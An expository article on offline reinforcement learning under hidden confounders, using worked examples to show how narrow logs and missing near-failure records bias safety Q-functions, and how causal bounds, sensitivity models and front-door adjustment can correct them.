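# Offline reinforcement learning with hidden confounders: how narrow data and missing near-failure records affect Q-functions and safety guarantees

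## Background: learning safety from logs that omit a cause

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns how to act from a fixed set of logged decisions and outcomes, with no new trials. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is dangerous when an error could crash a loaded truck on ice or give a patient too much of a drug. Hospitals and vehicle fleets, however, already keep records of what their staff did and what happened next. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the task as deriving a better policy from a dataset that an unknown policy produced, without interacting with the environment again.

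An offline learner cannot test its conclusions by acting on them, so defects in the records carry over into the controller. The two defects that matter most for learning safety are thin coverage and a missing cause. Coverage is thin because the people who produced the logs were mostly careful, so they seldom came near failure and seldom tried certain actions. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the safety of offline learning depends on what the dataset covers. As an example of a missing cause, *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) describes electronic medical records that include a patient's measurements but omit other things the doctor noticed and acted on. If those things also affected the patient's outcome, the records give a misleading picture of how well the treatments work.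 An action can then look perfectly safe in the logs but fail almost half the time in use.

### Safety as a value function

A *state* x is what the sensors record about a situation at one time step. An *action* u is what the controller does in that state, and a *policy* π is a rule that gives each action a probability, π(u | x), in each state. The system then moves to a next state x′ with *transition probability* P(x′ | x, u). If that probability depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier, the system is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An *episode* is a run of H steps.

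The *Q-function* is the expected future result of taking action u in state x and following a given policy from then on. In most of the literature the result is a sum of rewards. Safety does not at first look like a sum, since a single failure spoils an episode whatever happens in the rest of it. Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, proved that a change of bookkeeping removes the difficulty. Treat every unsafe state as absorbing, so that a system that enters one never leaves it. Add to the state a counter k of the steps that remain. Then pay a reward of 1 when the counter reaches zero in a safe state, and nothing at any other time. An episode now earns 1 if it stayed safe throughout and 0 if it did not, so the expected total reward is exactly the probability of staying safe. (The usual trick for turning a product into a sum, taking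 logarithms, fails here. As Hoshino and Nakahira point out, the chance of surviving one more step, given survival so far, is not a function of the current state alone.)

Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, carry this construction over to systems with hidden variables. Write V(x, k) for the probability of staying safe for k more steps from x under the policy π, and Q(x, k, u) for the same probability when the first action is u. For a safe state x and at least one remaining step,

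Q(x, k, u) = Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, u) · V(x′, k − 1)

V(x, k) = Σ_u π(u | x) · Q(x, k, u)

with V(x, 0) = 1 in every safe state and V = 0 in every unsafe one. This is the Bellman equation for safety. Its attraction for a learner with old logs is that it needs only one-step transition probabilities. The learner counts what followed each action, works backwards from the last step, and obtains a ten-step estimate for a policy that nobody has ever run for ten steps. The same economy makes the estimate fragile, because an error in a one-step probability enters again at every step back.

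Some work replaces the fixed number of steps with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discounted Q-function in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) is still a true probability. It is the probability of staying safe until an episode ends, where each step has a 1 − γ chance of being the last.

### Logged and interventional probabilities

Suppose the next state also depends on a variable w that the operator who produced the logs could see but that the logs omit. Such a variable is called a *hidden confounder*, or latent variable, and an MDP with one is a *confounded Markov decision process*. At each step, w is drawn from P(w | x). The operator sees x and w and takes action u with probability b(u | x, w), where b is the *behaviour policy*, which the learner does not know. The next state x′ is then drawn from P(x′ | x, u, w). The log contains x, u and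 x′.

Logs can omit a cause in ordinary settings. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, mention unrecorded road or weather conditions, which affect both how a driver brakes and how likely an accident is. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) traces confounding to logs from agents with sensors that the learner lacks. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an example from the video game Pong. Their demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot return it. Centre shots therefore nearly always score in the logs, and a learner that cannot see the opponent overrates them.

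What the learner can count is the *logged probability*, the frequency with which x′ followed u in the data. What it needs is the *interventional probability*, the frequency with which x′ would follow if a controller took u without knowledge of w. Causal theory writes the second as P(x′ | x, do(u)), where the "do" marks an action that someone sets from outside. In the notation used here the two are

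P_logged(x′ | x, u) = Σ_w P(x′ | x, u, w) · P(w | x) · [ b(u | x, w) / b(u | x) ]

P_interventional(x′ | x, u) = Σ_w P(x′ | x, u, w) · P(w | x)

where b(u | x) = Σ_w P(w | x) · b(u | x, w) is the overall share of visits to x on which the operator took u. The learner can count b(u | x). It cannot count b(u | x, w).

The formulas differ only in the bracketed ratio, which comes from Bayes' rule. An operator who looks at w chooses u more often under some values of w than under others, so the records of action u in state x are not a representative sample of the occasions on which the system was in x. The action therefore carries information about w, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives the gap between the two probabilities from this fact. There is no gap if the operator ignored w, since the ratio is then always 1, or if w does not affect the next state.

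This gap can appear even when the road or the patient stays the same between logging and deployment. Jing and Nakahira call the shift "spurious" because the underlying mechanism is the same, and only the decision-maker and what it can observe have changed. Liao and colleagues also address real differences between the data-collection site and the place of use, such as a different patient population, but treat them as a separate problem.

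A hidden variable such as w often turns an MDP into a partially observable one, where good decisions may depend on the whole history. Bruns-Smith and Zhou separate this problem from confounding with an assumption that Jing and Nakahira also make: given the current state, w is independent of everything earlier. Under this *memoryless* assumption, a controller that sees only x faces an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are the interventional ones. Standard methods would work if the controller knew these probabilities, so the only remaining problem is that the logs give different ones.

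*Coverage* is the extent to which the logs contain the states and actions that matter for the policy being evaluated. A behaviour policy is *narrow* if it visits few states or takes few of the available actions in them. A hidden confounder w adds a stricter requirement, *latent coverage*, which an action meets in a given state if the operator has taken it there under each value of w that can occur in that state. Unlike ordinary coverage, latent coverage can't be checked by counting records, because the logs don't record w.

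### A two-state example

In an appendix, Jing and Nakahira give an example small enough to work by hand. The system is either safe or unsafe, and once unsafe it stays unsafe. In the safe state, a hidden variable w is drawn anew at each step and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Action 1 keeps the system safe with probability 1 when w = 0 and 0.1 when w = 1. Action 0 keeps it safe with probability 0.9 when w = 0 and 1 when w = 1. The operator, who sees w, takes each action half the time when w = 0 and always takes action 0 when w = 1.

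Here is what 1,000 visits to the safe state look like on average:

| Hidden w | Action | Visits | Safe at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 | 225 |
| 0 | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none to count |

In the logs, which omit the first column, action 1 has 250 records and no failures, so its logged safety is 100%. Its interventional safety is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Jing and Nakahira give only these two numbers, but the same probabilities can be used for action 0. It has 750 records, 725 of them safe, so its logged safety is 96.7%, and its interventional safety is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 95%. Logged safety is therefore nearly right for action 0 but far too high for action 1, which reverses their ranking. A learner that picks the action with the higher logged safety will pick action 1, which fails 45% of the time.

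The error compounds over an episode. Because w is drawn independently at each step, the Bellman equation for a controller that always takes the same action gives the one-step safety probability raised to the number of steps. Over ten steps of action 1, the learner predicts a safety probability of 1, but the true value is 0.55^10, or about 0.003. For action 0, the predicted value is 0.71 and the true value is 0.60.

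These ten-step figures depend on the memoryless assumption. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes hidden variables that arise afresh, such as an accident in the middle of a treatment, from *global* confounders that stay fixed for a whole episode, such as an unrecorded genetic condition. If w in the example were global, ten steps of action 1 would be safe about half the time, because they would always be safe when w was 0 and practically never when it was 1. Ten steps of action 0 would be safe 67% of the time. These figures differ from the memoryless ones but rank the actions by true safety in the same order. The state would also no longer be Markovian, because a system that has survived several rounds of action 1 very probably has w = 0.

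A modeller who checks the learned probabilities against held-out logs from the same operator will find no error, because the probabilities accurately describe that operator's record. The operator kept the system safe on 975 of the 1,000 visits. Weighting the logged safety of each action by how often the operator chose it (a quarter of the time for action 1, three quarters for action 0) gives exactly 0.975. But the probabilities are wrong for any controller that cannot see w. A controller that copies the operator's overall frequencies without seeing w keeps the system safe on only 85% of steps (0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.95).

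### Why more records of the same kind do not help

A larger dataset would not correct the false 100%, because every new record comes from an occasion on which w was 0. After 250 uses of action 1 without a failure, the standard 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.2%. After 25,000 such uses, it is about 0.012%. More data therefore narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, while the true failure rate for a controller that cannot see w is 45%.

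Different systems can generate the same logs. Suppose that in a second system w has no effect, action 1 is always safe, action 0 is safe 29 times in 30, and the operator picks action 1 at random a quarter of the time. Its logs have the same distribution as the first system's: a quarter of the records show action 1, all safe, and the rest show action 0, safe 96.7% of the time. No statistical procedure can distinguish the two systems using such logs, yet the true probability that action 1 is safe is 0.55 in the first system and 1 in the second. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. The probability that action 1 is safe is not identified here, though the logs do confine it to an interval.

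Kausik and colleagues proved the general version. They construct pairs of confounded MDPs, each with its own behaviour policy, that produce identically distributed data but give the same new policy very different values. The value is the total reward over H steps, which lies between 0 and H, and the two values can differ by nearly H. For ten steps, their formula gives a difference of 9.8. The confounders in these pairs are memoryless, the easy kind, so the obstacle arises even without hidden variables that have long histories. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) accordingly describes conventional ways of learning a model from such logs as "fundamentally inconsistent", meaning that their estimates fail to approach the truth as data accumulate.

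*Pessimism*, the standard safeguard in offline reinforcement learning, doesn't protect against this problem either. It ranks actions by a lower estimate of their value, usually lower where there are fewer records. In the 1,000 visits above, a 95% lower limit on safety is about 0.988 for action 1 and roughly 0.955 for action 0, so pessimism still wrongly ranks action 1 higher. Pessimism guards against estimates based on too little evidence, but action 1 has plenty of evidence that is misleading. A *safety certificate* is a test that each action must pass before the controller takes it, together with a proof that passing it limits long-term risk. It has the same problem if its Q-function comes straight from the logs. The certificate that Jing and Nakahira build needs a Q-function that another method has already corrected.

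### Changing the operator

The bias comes from the operator's choices, so it changes when the operator changes, even if the system stays the same. We can see this in the example by varying only how often the operator takes action 1 under each value of w.

| Takes action 1 when w = 0 | Takes action 1 when w = 1 | Logged safety of action 1 | Logged safety of action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | 100% | 96.7% |
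| 50% | 2% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 85% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 95% |
| 2% | 50% | 13.5% | 93.4% |

The true figures are 55% and 95% in every row.

In the second row, the operator takes action 1 one time in fifty when it is dangerous. This formally restores latent coverage, since every action now occurs under every value of w, but the logged safety of action 1 is still about 96.5%. Action 0 now correctly ranks as safer, but the difference is so small (0.9662 against 0.9654) that a modest sample could put either action first. Over ten steps, the logged probabilities predict 0.70 for action 1 and 0.71 for action 0, so an engineer could reasonably treat the two as interchangeable, although the true probabilities are still 0.003 and 0.60.

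Latent coverage leaves the bias in place but makes a correction possible in principle for someone who knows w. Bruns-Smith and Zhou derive the exact correction, which weights each record by b(u | x) / b(u | x, w), the inverse of the ratio in the logged formula. In the second row, the operator takes action 1 on 26% of all visits, so a record of action 1 under w = 0 should count 0.26 / 0.50 = 0.52 times and a record under w = 1 should count 0.26 / 0.02 = 13 times. On average, 1,000 visits produce 250 records of action 1 under w = 0, all safe, and 10 under w = 1, one of them safe. The weighted safe total is 130 + 13 = 143 out of 260, or 55%. The weight grows as the action becomes rarer under a given w, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that it has no upper limit unless one assumes a bound. In the first row, the weight is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

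If the operator takes action 1 equally often under both values of w, the estimate from the logs is correct. The operator may know w and need not act at random in general, as long as the choice of this action in this state does not vary with w. The operator in the last row has the opposite habit and takes action 1 mostly when it does harm, so the logs make a bad action look far worse than it is. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the operator. The driving example from Liao and colleagues could easily have the same bias as the last row, because if drivers brake hardest on the slipperiest roads, the records will show hard braking alongside accidents it did not cause.

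### An unrecorded cause, an untried action, too few records

The example has more than one fault, and the faults need different remedies. In the third row of the table, the *unrecorded cause* alone makes the estimate wrong, however long the logs are. The operator takes both actions under both values of w, but the learner cannot tell which value applied in each record. The remedy is to record w or a proxy for it. If w is recorded, the learner can estimate the safety of action 1 separately for each value and average the two estimates with equal weight, which gives 0.55 whatever the operator's habits were.

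That remedy fails for the original operator, who never took action 1 when w was 1. Recording w would reveal an empty cell where the logs had shown a reassuring 100%, which is useful, but it would not fill the cell. This fault is an *untried action*, and it can occur without a hidden variable. If an operator never used the emergency brake above a certain speed, the logs contain no information on what the brake does there, even if they record every variable. The missing number has to come from a trial or from other knowledge, such as the physics of the brake. An untried action is easy to spot in ordinary logs because its count is zero. When w is missing, the zero is hidden because records from both values of w are counted together. In the original example, action 1 accounts for a quarter of all records, so an audit of the dataset would not flag it.

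*Too few records* is the only one of these faults that more logs of the same kind will fix. If the logs record w for the operator in the second row, a thousand visits give the learner only ten records of action 1 under w = 1. With probability 0.35, all ten end in failure, and the learner then estimates the overall safety of action 1 at 50%. If three of the ten avoid failure, the estimate is 65%. A hundred thousand visits supply a thousand such records, and the typical error falls to about half a percentage point. If the logs omit w, the estimate converges to 96.5% as visits accumulate.

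Records are scarcest in *near-failure states*, where failure is close but can still be avoided. The two-state example has none, because its system is either fine or beyond recovery, but most physical systems have many, such as a car that is already sliding or a patient whose blood pressure has begun to drop. Hoshino and Nakahira begin by observing that such states can be impractical to sample. Competent operators also rarely enter them. If a driver enters a slide once in 1,000 steps and tries a particular recovery manoeuvre one time in twenty, a log of 100,000 steps holds about five records of it. The Bellman equation then propagates whatever outcomes those five records happen to contain to the Q-value of every state from which a slide can begin.

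In practice, these faults tend to occur together because operators avoid the risky action when they see danger. The remaining records make the action look better than it is, and the records that would correct this impression are missing. A skilled enough operator also keeps the system away from states that would show how failures begin. The original operator in the example was careful in this way and lost the system on only 25 visits in 1,000.

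## What unlimited logs can and cannot determine

The logs in the two-state example narrow down how safe action 1 is but do not determine it exactly. The operator took action 1 on 250 of every 1,000 visits to the safe state, and the system stayed safe each time. A controller that always takes action 1 would also have kept the system safe on those 250 visits. Action 1 must therefore be safe on at least a quarter of visits, whatever w was on the other 750. *Partial identification* means finding the whole range of values consistent with unlimited logs.

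### One step: what the operator did, and what nobody saw

Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend this reasoning to every action and every next state, with a bounding method that goes back to a 1990 paper by Charles Manski on treatment effects. Sort the visits to state x into those on which the operator took action u and those on which the operator did something else. The first group makes up a share b(u | x) of the visits, and the logs contain its outcomes. For the second group, nobody knows what u would have led to. So

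P_interventional(x′ | x, u) = b(u | x) · P_logged(x′ | x, u) + [1 − b(u | x)] · (an unknown number between 0 and 1)

Setting the unknown number to 0 and then to 1 gives the lower and upper limits. The distance between them is 1 − b(u | x), the probability that the operator did something else. The logs contain no information about an action that the operator never took, so its interval runs from 0 to 1. The formula doesn't need latent coverage, because if the operator avoided u under some value of w, those visits fall into the second group.

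In the example, the one-step safety of action 1 lies between 0.25 and 1, and that of action 0 lies between 0.725 (0.75 × 0.967) and 0.975. The true values from Jing and Nakahira's probabilities, 0.55 and 0.95, fall within these ranges. A rule that picks the action with the better worst case chooses action 0, which is correct, whereas ordinary pessimism chose action 1.

The intervals overlap, though, so the logs are not enough to prove that action 0 is safer. The second system from the background section, in which w has no effect and action 1 never fails, generates the same logs and therefore the same intervals. The worst-case rule selects action 0 there too, but this is the wrong choice and results in one extra failure in 30 uses. In the first system, choosing action 1 would have resulted in 12 extra failures in 30 uses.

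### Many steps: the causal Bellman equation

To bound a Q-function, Zhang and Bareinboim put the one-step limits into the Bellman equation and ask which permitted transition probabilities make the value lowest. The answer is to send all the unknown probability to the worst state there is:

Q_low(x, u) = b(u | x) · [ R(x, u) + γ Σ_x′ P_logged(x′ | x, u) · V_low(x′) ] + [1 − b(u | x)] · [ r_min + γ · min_x′ V_low(x′) ]

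V_low(x) = Σ_u π(u | x) · Q_low(x, u)

Here R(x, u) is the average logged reward, r_min is the lowest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. This is the *causal Bellman equation*. Its first term is the ordinary Bellman equation applied to the visits on which the operator took u, and its second term uses the lowest reward and the worst state for all other visits. The upper limit has the same form, but with the highest reward and the best state. Zhang and Bareinboim argue that the limits are *sharp*, meaning that no method can narrow them without a further assumption.

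They state the equation for discounted rewards. For the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps it becomes simpler, because the worst state is an unsafe one and its value is zero:

Q_low(x, k, u) = b(u | x) · Σ_x′ P_logged(x′ | x, u) · V_low(x′, k − 1)

For a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state, this lower limit is the share of logged episodes in which the operator made every choice the policy would have made and the system survived. The calculation assumes that the policy would have crashed in every episode where the operator chose differently.

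The safety probability for ten steps of action 0 is therefore between 0.725^10 and 0.975^10, or about 0.04 and 0.78. The true value is 0.60. For ten steps of action 1, it is between about one in a million and 1.

An engineer could use the interval for action 0 to prove that always taking action 0 fails a requirement of an 80% chance of staying safe for ten steps. The logs can support only weak safety guarantees, because the interval's lower limit stays above one half for two steps, while the true probability does so for thirteen.

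A lower limit of 90% on safety over ten steps requires the operator to have matched the policy throughout at least 90% of episodes, which means agreeing on about 99% of individual steps. Without further assumptions, the logs can therefore support such a guarantee only for policies that do almost exactly what the operator did. Matching the operator's overall action frequencies is not enough if the operator's actions varied. In the example, a policy that copies those frequencies without seeing w takes a different action from the operator on 37.5% of visits, so its one-step safety could be anywhere between 0.61 and 0.98, although the operator's was 0.975.

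Knowledge of the physics can narrow the interval. The equation allows an unobserved action to send the system straight to the worst state, however distant. But a car moving at walking pace 100 metres from the nearest obstacle cannot crash in the next tenth of a second, whatever the braking or steering. The minimum therefore only has to cover the states the car can reach. This helps most far from failure, because in near-failure states the unsafe set is within reach and the bound stays as loose as before.

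Using the equation as written requires estimates of every transition probability, but Zhang and Bareinboim also give two algorithms that learn the limits directly from logged episodes. Standard methods reweight each logged step by how likely the operator was to take the action, but that likelihood depends on w, which the learner cannot observe. The new algorithms use the target policy's probabilities instead. Where the operator's action differs from the target's, they substitute the lowest current state-value estimate for the lower limit and the highest for the upper limit. Both algorithms converge to the limits in the equation as the logs grow.

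### Assuming a limit on the operator's response to w

The bounds so far allow for an operator whose choices depended on w completely. That may be more suspicion than a setting deserves. A *sensitivity model* puts a limit on the dependence. The odds of an action are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it, and the model assumes that knowing w never multiplies or divides those odds by more than a factor Γ:

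1/Γ ≤ [ b(u | x, w) / (1 − b(u | x, w)) ] ÷ [ b(u | x) / (1 − b(u | x)) ] ≤ Γ

Γ is 1 if the operator ignored w, and 2 if knowing w at most doubled or halved the odds. Its value has to come from outside the logs. Bruns-Smith and Zhou, who use this model, suggest that experts choose it by comparison with recorded variables. For example, if smoking shifts the odds of a treatment by a factor of 1.5, an analyst who doubts that any unrecorded variable shifts them by twice that factor might set Γ to 3.

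Limiting the odds also limits the correction weight b(u | x) / b(u | x, w) from the background section. The weight must lie between α = b(u | x) + [1 − b(u | x)] / Γ and β = b(u | x) + Γ · [1 − b(u | x)], and it must average 1 over the records of each action. The learner doesn't know the weights, but it can search for the permitted weights that make an action look worst.

That search is the core of the robust fitted-Q method. Ordinary *fitted-Q evaluation* starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it fits a regression that predicts, from the state and action, the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Bruns-Smith and Zhou replace the average in that regression with the lowest average the weights allow. The lowest average puts weight β on the worst outcomes and α on the rest, which works out as

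α · (mean outcome) + (1 − α) · (mean of the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes)

With Γ = 3, the second term averages the worst quarter of what followed the action. Because the solution has this closed form, standard regression software can compute it even when the state consists of many continuous measurements. The cut-off for the worst outcomes is an estimate, so Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction that makes the Q-function less sensitive to errors in that estimate. Robust fitted-Q *evaluation* uses this method to score a given policy. Working backward in time, robust fitted-Q *iteration* also learns a policy by taking the action with the highest worst-case value at each step.

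### What a finite factor assumes in the example

Bruns-Smith and Zhou's limits are easy to compute for the two-state example, which their paper does not cover. The operator from the background section uses action 1 on 2% of visits when w = 1 and on 26% of visits overall. The odds of action 1 are therefore 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 when w = 1 and 0.351 overall, which differ by a factor of about 17. Any Γ below that factor excludes the true system.

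| Assumed limit Γ | One-step safety, action 1 | One-step safety, action 0 | Ten-step lower limit, action 1 | Ten-step lower limit, action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.914 to 0.982 | 0.949 to 0.972 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 17.2 | 0.55 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| no limit | 0.25 to 0.99 | 0.72 to 0.975 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| *true value* | *0.55* | *0.95* | *0.003* | *0.60* |

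At Γ = 3, the method already ranks the actions correctly by a clear margin, but it would certify a 41% chance of surviving ten steps of action 1, when the true chance is 0.3%. At Γ = 17.2, the lower limits are valid for both actions, but the guarantee for action 0 has lost most of its usefulness.

The original operator is a worse case because the odds of action 1 were zero when w = 1. Dividing 0.333 by a finite factor never gives zero, so an operator who never takes a particular action under some value of w violates every sensitivity model of this kind, however large its Γ.

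For every finite Γ, however large, the robust method returns the same false 100% as the naive one and ranks action 1 first. All the logged outcomes of action 1 are safe, so any weighted average of them is 100%, even one that counts only the worst quarter or the worst thousandth. The causal Bellman equation returned 0.25. Neither Bruns-Smith and Zhou nor Zhang and Bareinboim draw this contrast, but it follows directly from the two formulas. It matters for safety because reweighting only changes how much the recorded outcomes count, so it cannot add a failure that nobody recorded. If an operator is careful enough to leave no failures under a risky action, a sensitivity analysis will overestimate that action's safety just as an ordinary estimate does.

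### Hidden causes that are redrawn and hidden causes that persist

Kausik and colleagues first show how much a sensitivity limit helps in general when confounders are memoryless. They construct pairs of systems that the logs cannot distinguish but whose values differ by 2εH over H steps, where ε is an adjustable parameter. In one system, the favourable value of the hidden variable is slightly more common, but the operator takes the key action slightly less often when that value occurs. In the other system, both differences are reversed. The differences cancel in the logs, but not for a controller that always takes the key action.

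With ε = 0.05, the operator's factor Γ is about 1.25, but over ten steps the values differ by 1 out of a possible 10. Kausik and colleagues conclude that when Γ exceeds 1, this class of systems has no *consistent* estimate, meaning one that approaches the true value as data accumulate.

Limiting the strength of confounding, Γ, also bounds the error. If Γ = 1 + ε, the error of ordinary fitted-Q evaluation with unlimited data grows no faster than εH² for small ε, where H is the episode length. A little confounding therefore causes little error over a short episode, but the worst case grows with the square of the length. Kausik and colleagues note that turning the ordinary estimate into a guaranteed lower bound requires subtracting at least εH²/2. For ten steps and Γ = 1.1, that is half the maximum possible value.

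Methods that use the particular logs give better limits than a flat subtraction. One such method, confounded fitted-Q evaluation, searches for the worst permitted explanation separately at each step. Kausik and colleagues instead propose searching for a single worst system that stays the same throughout the episode, and prove that the resulting limit is never looser. It can be tighter because a single system cannot be bad in one way at step three and in a contradictory way at step four. In the two-state example, the two limits would be equal because the worst case is the same at every step.

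Persistent confounders can both hurt and help. They can make fitted-Q evaluation fail even when the operator ignored the hidden variable. In Kausik and colleagues' construction, the operator flips a fair coin between two actions at each of H steps. A hidden condition starts out good and stays good only as long as every action so far has been action 1. While it lasts, action 1 always leads to the rewarding state. After that, the rewarding state comes up only once in H steps on average. A policy that always takes action 1 earns the full reward of H. The coin-flipping operator loses the good condition within a few steps in nearly every episode, so nearly all the logged uses of action 1 come after that, when it rarely leads to the rewarding state. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the estimate of the policy's value stays below 30, while the true value is 1,000.

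That error is an underestimate, which a safety engineer could accept, but the same mechanism can also produce overestimates. Consider a brake that overheats only after ten applications in a row and has no temperature sensor. In logs from drivers who seldom brake more than twice in a row, the brake would look reliable, and a Bellman equation would chain those short records into a false prediction that it stays reliable over long runs of braking.

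On the good side, a global confounder, fixed for the whole episode, leaves traces throughout it. For this case Kausik and colleagues give a method that is consistent with no limit on Γ. It sorts the episodes into clusters with similar dynamics, evaluates the policy within each cluster, and averages the results by cluster size. The proof needs the following conditions:

- Episodes must be long compared with the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps the system takes to forget where it started.
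- Any two values of the hidden variable must produce noticeably different transitions in some state and action that both visit often.
- The logs must cover the states and actions that the new policy uses.

The first condition is unavoidable. Kausik and colleagues construct two systems that differ only in a remote group of states. No logged episode lasts long enough to reach them, so even unlimited logs from the two systems would be identical. Yet the values of a policy started in those states differ by 94% of the maximum. Near-failure states are often remote in this way. If an unrecorded medical condition is detectable only when a patient is close to collapse, and the doctors always step in earlier, the clusters will not separate.

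The coverage condition fails for the original operator in the two-state example. If w were global, clustering could recover it almost perfectly, since only one in 1,024 episodes with w = 0 would have ten uses of action 0 in a row by chance. But the cluster with w = 1 would still contain no record of action 1.

A cruder method still gives bounds here, without clusters or the memoryless assumption. It counts the episodes in which the operator took action 0 throughout and the system survived, because these would have gone the same way under a controller that always takes action 0. With a global w, they make up 50% of all episodes. In another 4.5%, action 0 failed before the operator had tried anything else. The probability that ten steps of action 0 are safe is therefore between 0.50 and 0.95, and the true value is 0.67.

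### Wide intervals or untestable assumptions

The usual complaint about assumption-free intervals is that they are too wide to act on. Bruns-Smith and Zhou similarly describe bounds of this type as generally much more conservative than sensitivity analysis. The example supports this, since nobody would commission a controller with a guaranteed survival chance of only 4%, even though the real chance is 60%.

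If the limits are sharp, however, their width is not a defect of the method, because some system that generates exactly these logs has a 4% chance. Ruling that system out takes knowledge from outside the logs. Bruns-Smith and Zhou acknowledge that a sensitivity limit is knowledge of this kind and that observational data cannot test it. The two systems with identical logs show that the data cannot even distinguish a Γ of 1 from an infinite one. The true Γ is 1 in the system where the operator chose at random, but no finite Γ is large enough for the system where the operator never took action 1 when w was 1.

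The choice between the two approaches depends on how the operator used the hidden variable. Bruns-Smith and Zhou have in mind hospital records in which vital signs explain most decisions and something like the patient's mood explains a little of the rest. A modest Γ is believable there, but much less so for the variables that matter most to safety, because competent people rule out dangerous actions rather than choose them slightly less often. A driver who sees black ice avoids braking hard, and a doctor who knows of an allergy does not prescribe the drug. Comparison with recorded variables is a poor guide to Γ in these cases, since the operator may not have treated any of them as a veto.

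Instead of choosing a value of Γ, analysts can report the largest value at which a conclusion still holds. For the 2% operator, the claim that action 0 is at least 90% safe for one step holds up to a Γ of about 8.5, while the same claim for action 1 holds only up to about 3.6. This comparison correctly shows that the claim about action 1 is less secure. For the original operator, however, the claim about action 1 holds at every Γ, so the most dangerous claim in the example appears completely robust. An analyst who gets this result should check whether the logs contain any failures under that action. If they contain none, the causal Bellman equation better reflects the uncertainty, even if its bounds are wide.

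## Recovering the Q-function with extra recorded variables

The interval for action 1 ran from 0.25 to 1 because the logs contained only states and actions. Recording w would help, but this is often impossible. The logs may instead contain another variable with a known connection to the action or to w. Such a variable can make the Q-function exact again if the assumed connection is real and the logs contain the combinations of values that the correction needs.

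### Mediators and the front-door formula

A *mediator* is a recorded variable m that carries the whole effect of an action on the next state. When a driver presses the brake pedal, the pressure in the brake lines might be one, since the pedal changes the pressure and the pressure slows the car. The *front-door formula*, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, splits the effect of the action at m. It first takes from the logs how each action changes m. It then takes how m changes the next state among records with the same action, and averages the result over the actions the operator took:

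Q(x, k, u) = Σ_m P(m | x, u) · Σ_u′ b(u′ | x) · Q_M(x, k, u′, m)

Q_M(x, k, u′, m) = Σ_x′ P_logged(x′ | x, u′, m) · V(x′, k − 1)

Here u is the action under evaluation and u′ ranges over the operator's actions in state x. Chengchun Shi and colleagues built an evaluation method on this formula in 2024, and Jing and Nakahira use it as one way to get the Q-function for their safety certificate. They assume that the action affects the next state only through m, that w affects m only through the operator's choice of action, and that nothing else links m to the next state once x and u are fixed.

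A variant of the two-state example shows the formula at work. Let the safety probabilities now depend on what the brakes do and not on what the operator commands. Hard braking (m = 1) is safe with probability 1 when w = 0 and 0.1 when w = 1, and gentle braking (m = 0) with probability 0.9 and 1. The brakes deliver the commanded level nine times in ten and the other level otherwise, whatever w is. The operator commands hard braking (action 1) half the time when w = 0 and never when w = 1. On average, 10,000 visits to the safe state look like this:

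| Action | Braking | Visits | Safe at the next step | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hard | 2,250 | 2,250 | 100% |
| 1 | gentle | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| 0 | hard | 750 | 300 | 40% |
| 0 | gentle | 6,750 | 6,525 | 96.7% |

The logged safety rate of action 1 is 2,475 out of 2,500, or 99%. The front-door formula averages the safety rate under hard braking over the operator's actions, which gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. The same average for gentle braking is 0.95. Action 1 produces hard braking nine times in ten, so its corrected safety rate is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.59. For action 0 the formula gives 0.91. Both results match the true values. Over ten steps of action 1, the probability of staying safe is 0.90 using the logged rate and 0.005 using the corrected rate.

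The operator in this example never commanded hard braking when w was 1. Recording w would reveal this gap but not fill it. Recording the mediator fills it because the brakes sometimes went on hard by mistake. This happened on 500 visits with w = 1, and the system survived 50 of them. The front-door formula therefore does not need latent coverage of the action, but the logs must pair every mediator value that the evaluated action can produce with every action the operator uses in that state.

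Because of this requirement, the method would fail if the brakes were perfectly reliable. Hard braking would then never occur under action 0, so there would be no records from which to estimate the 40% in the table. If the brakes misfired one time in a hundred, 10,000 visits would supply 75 records of hard braking under action 0, and the estimate for action 1 would typically be off by about four percentage points.

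For an action that the operator never took, the logs have no records for estimating P(m | x, u) either, so the formula is undefined. But this distribution may be easy to measure separately. An engineer could test how an untried brake command changes line pressure on a stationary vehicle, without risking a crash. The logs would supply the rest of the formula, as long as they include the pressures that the new command produces. The formula would still be undefined for an emergency brake that generates more pressure than any logged stop.

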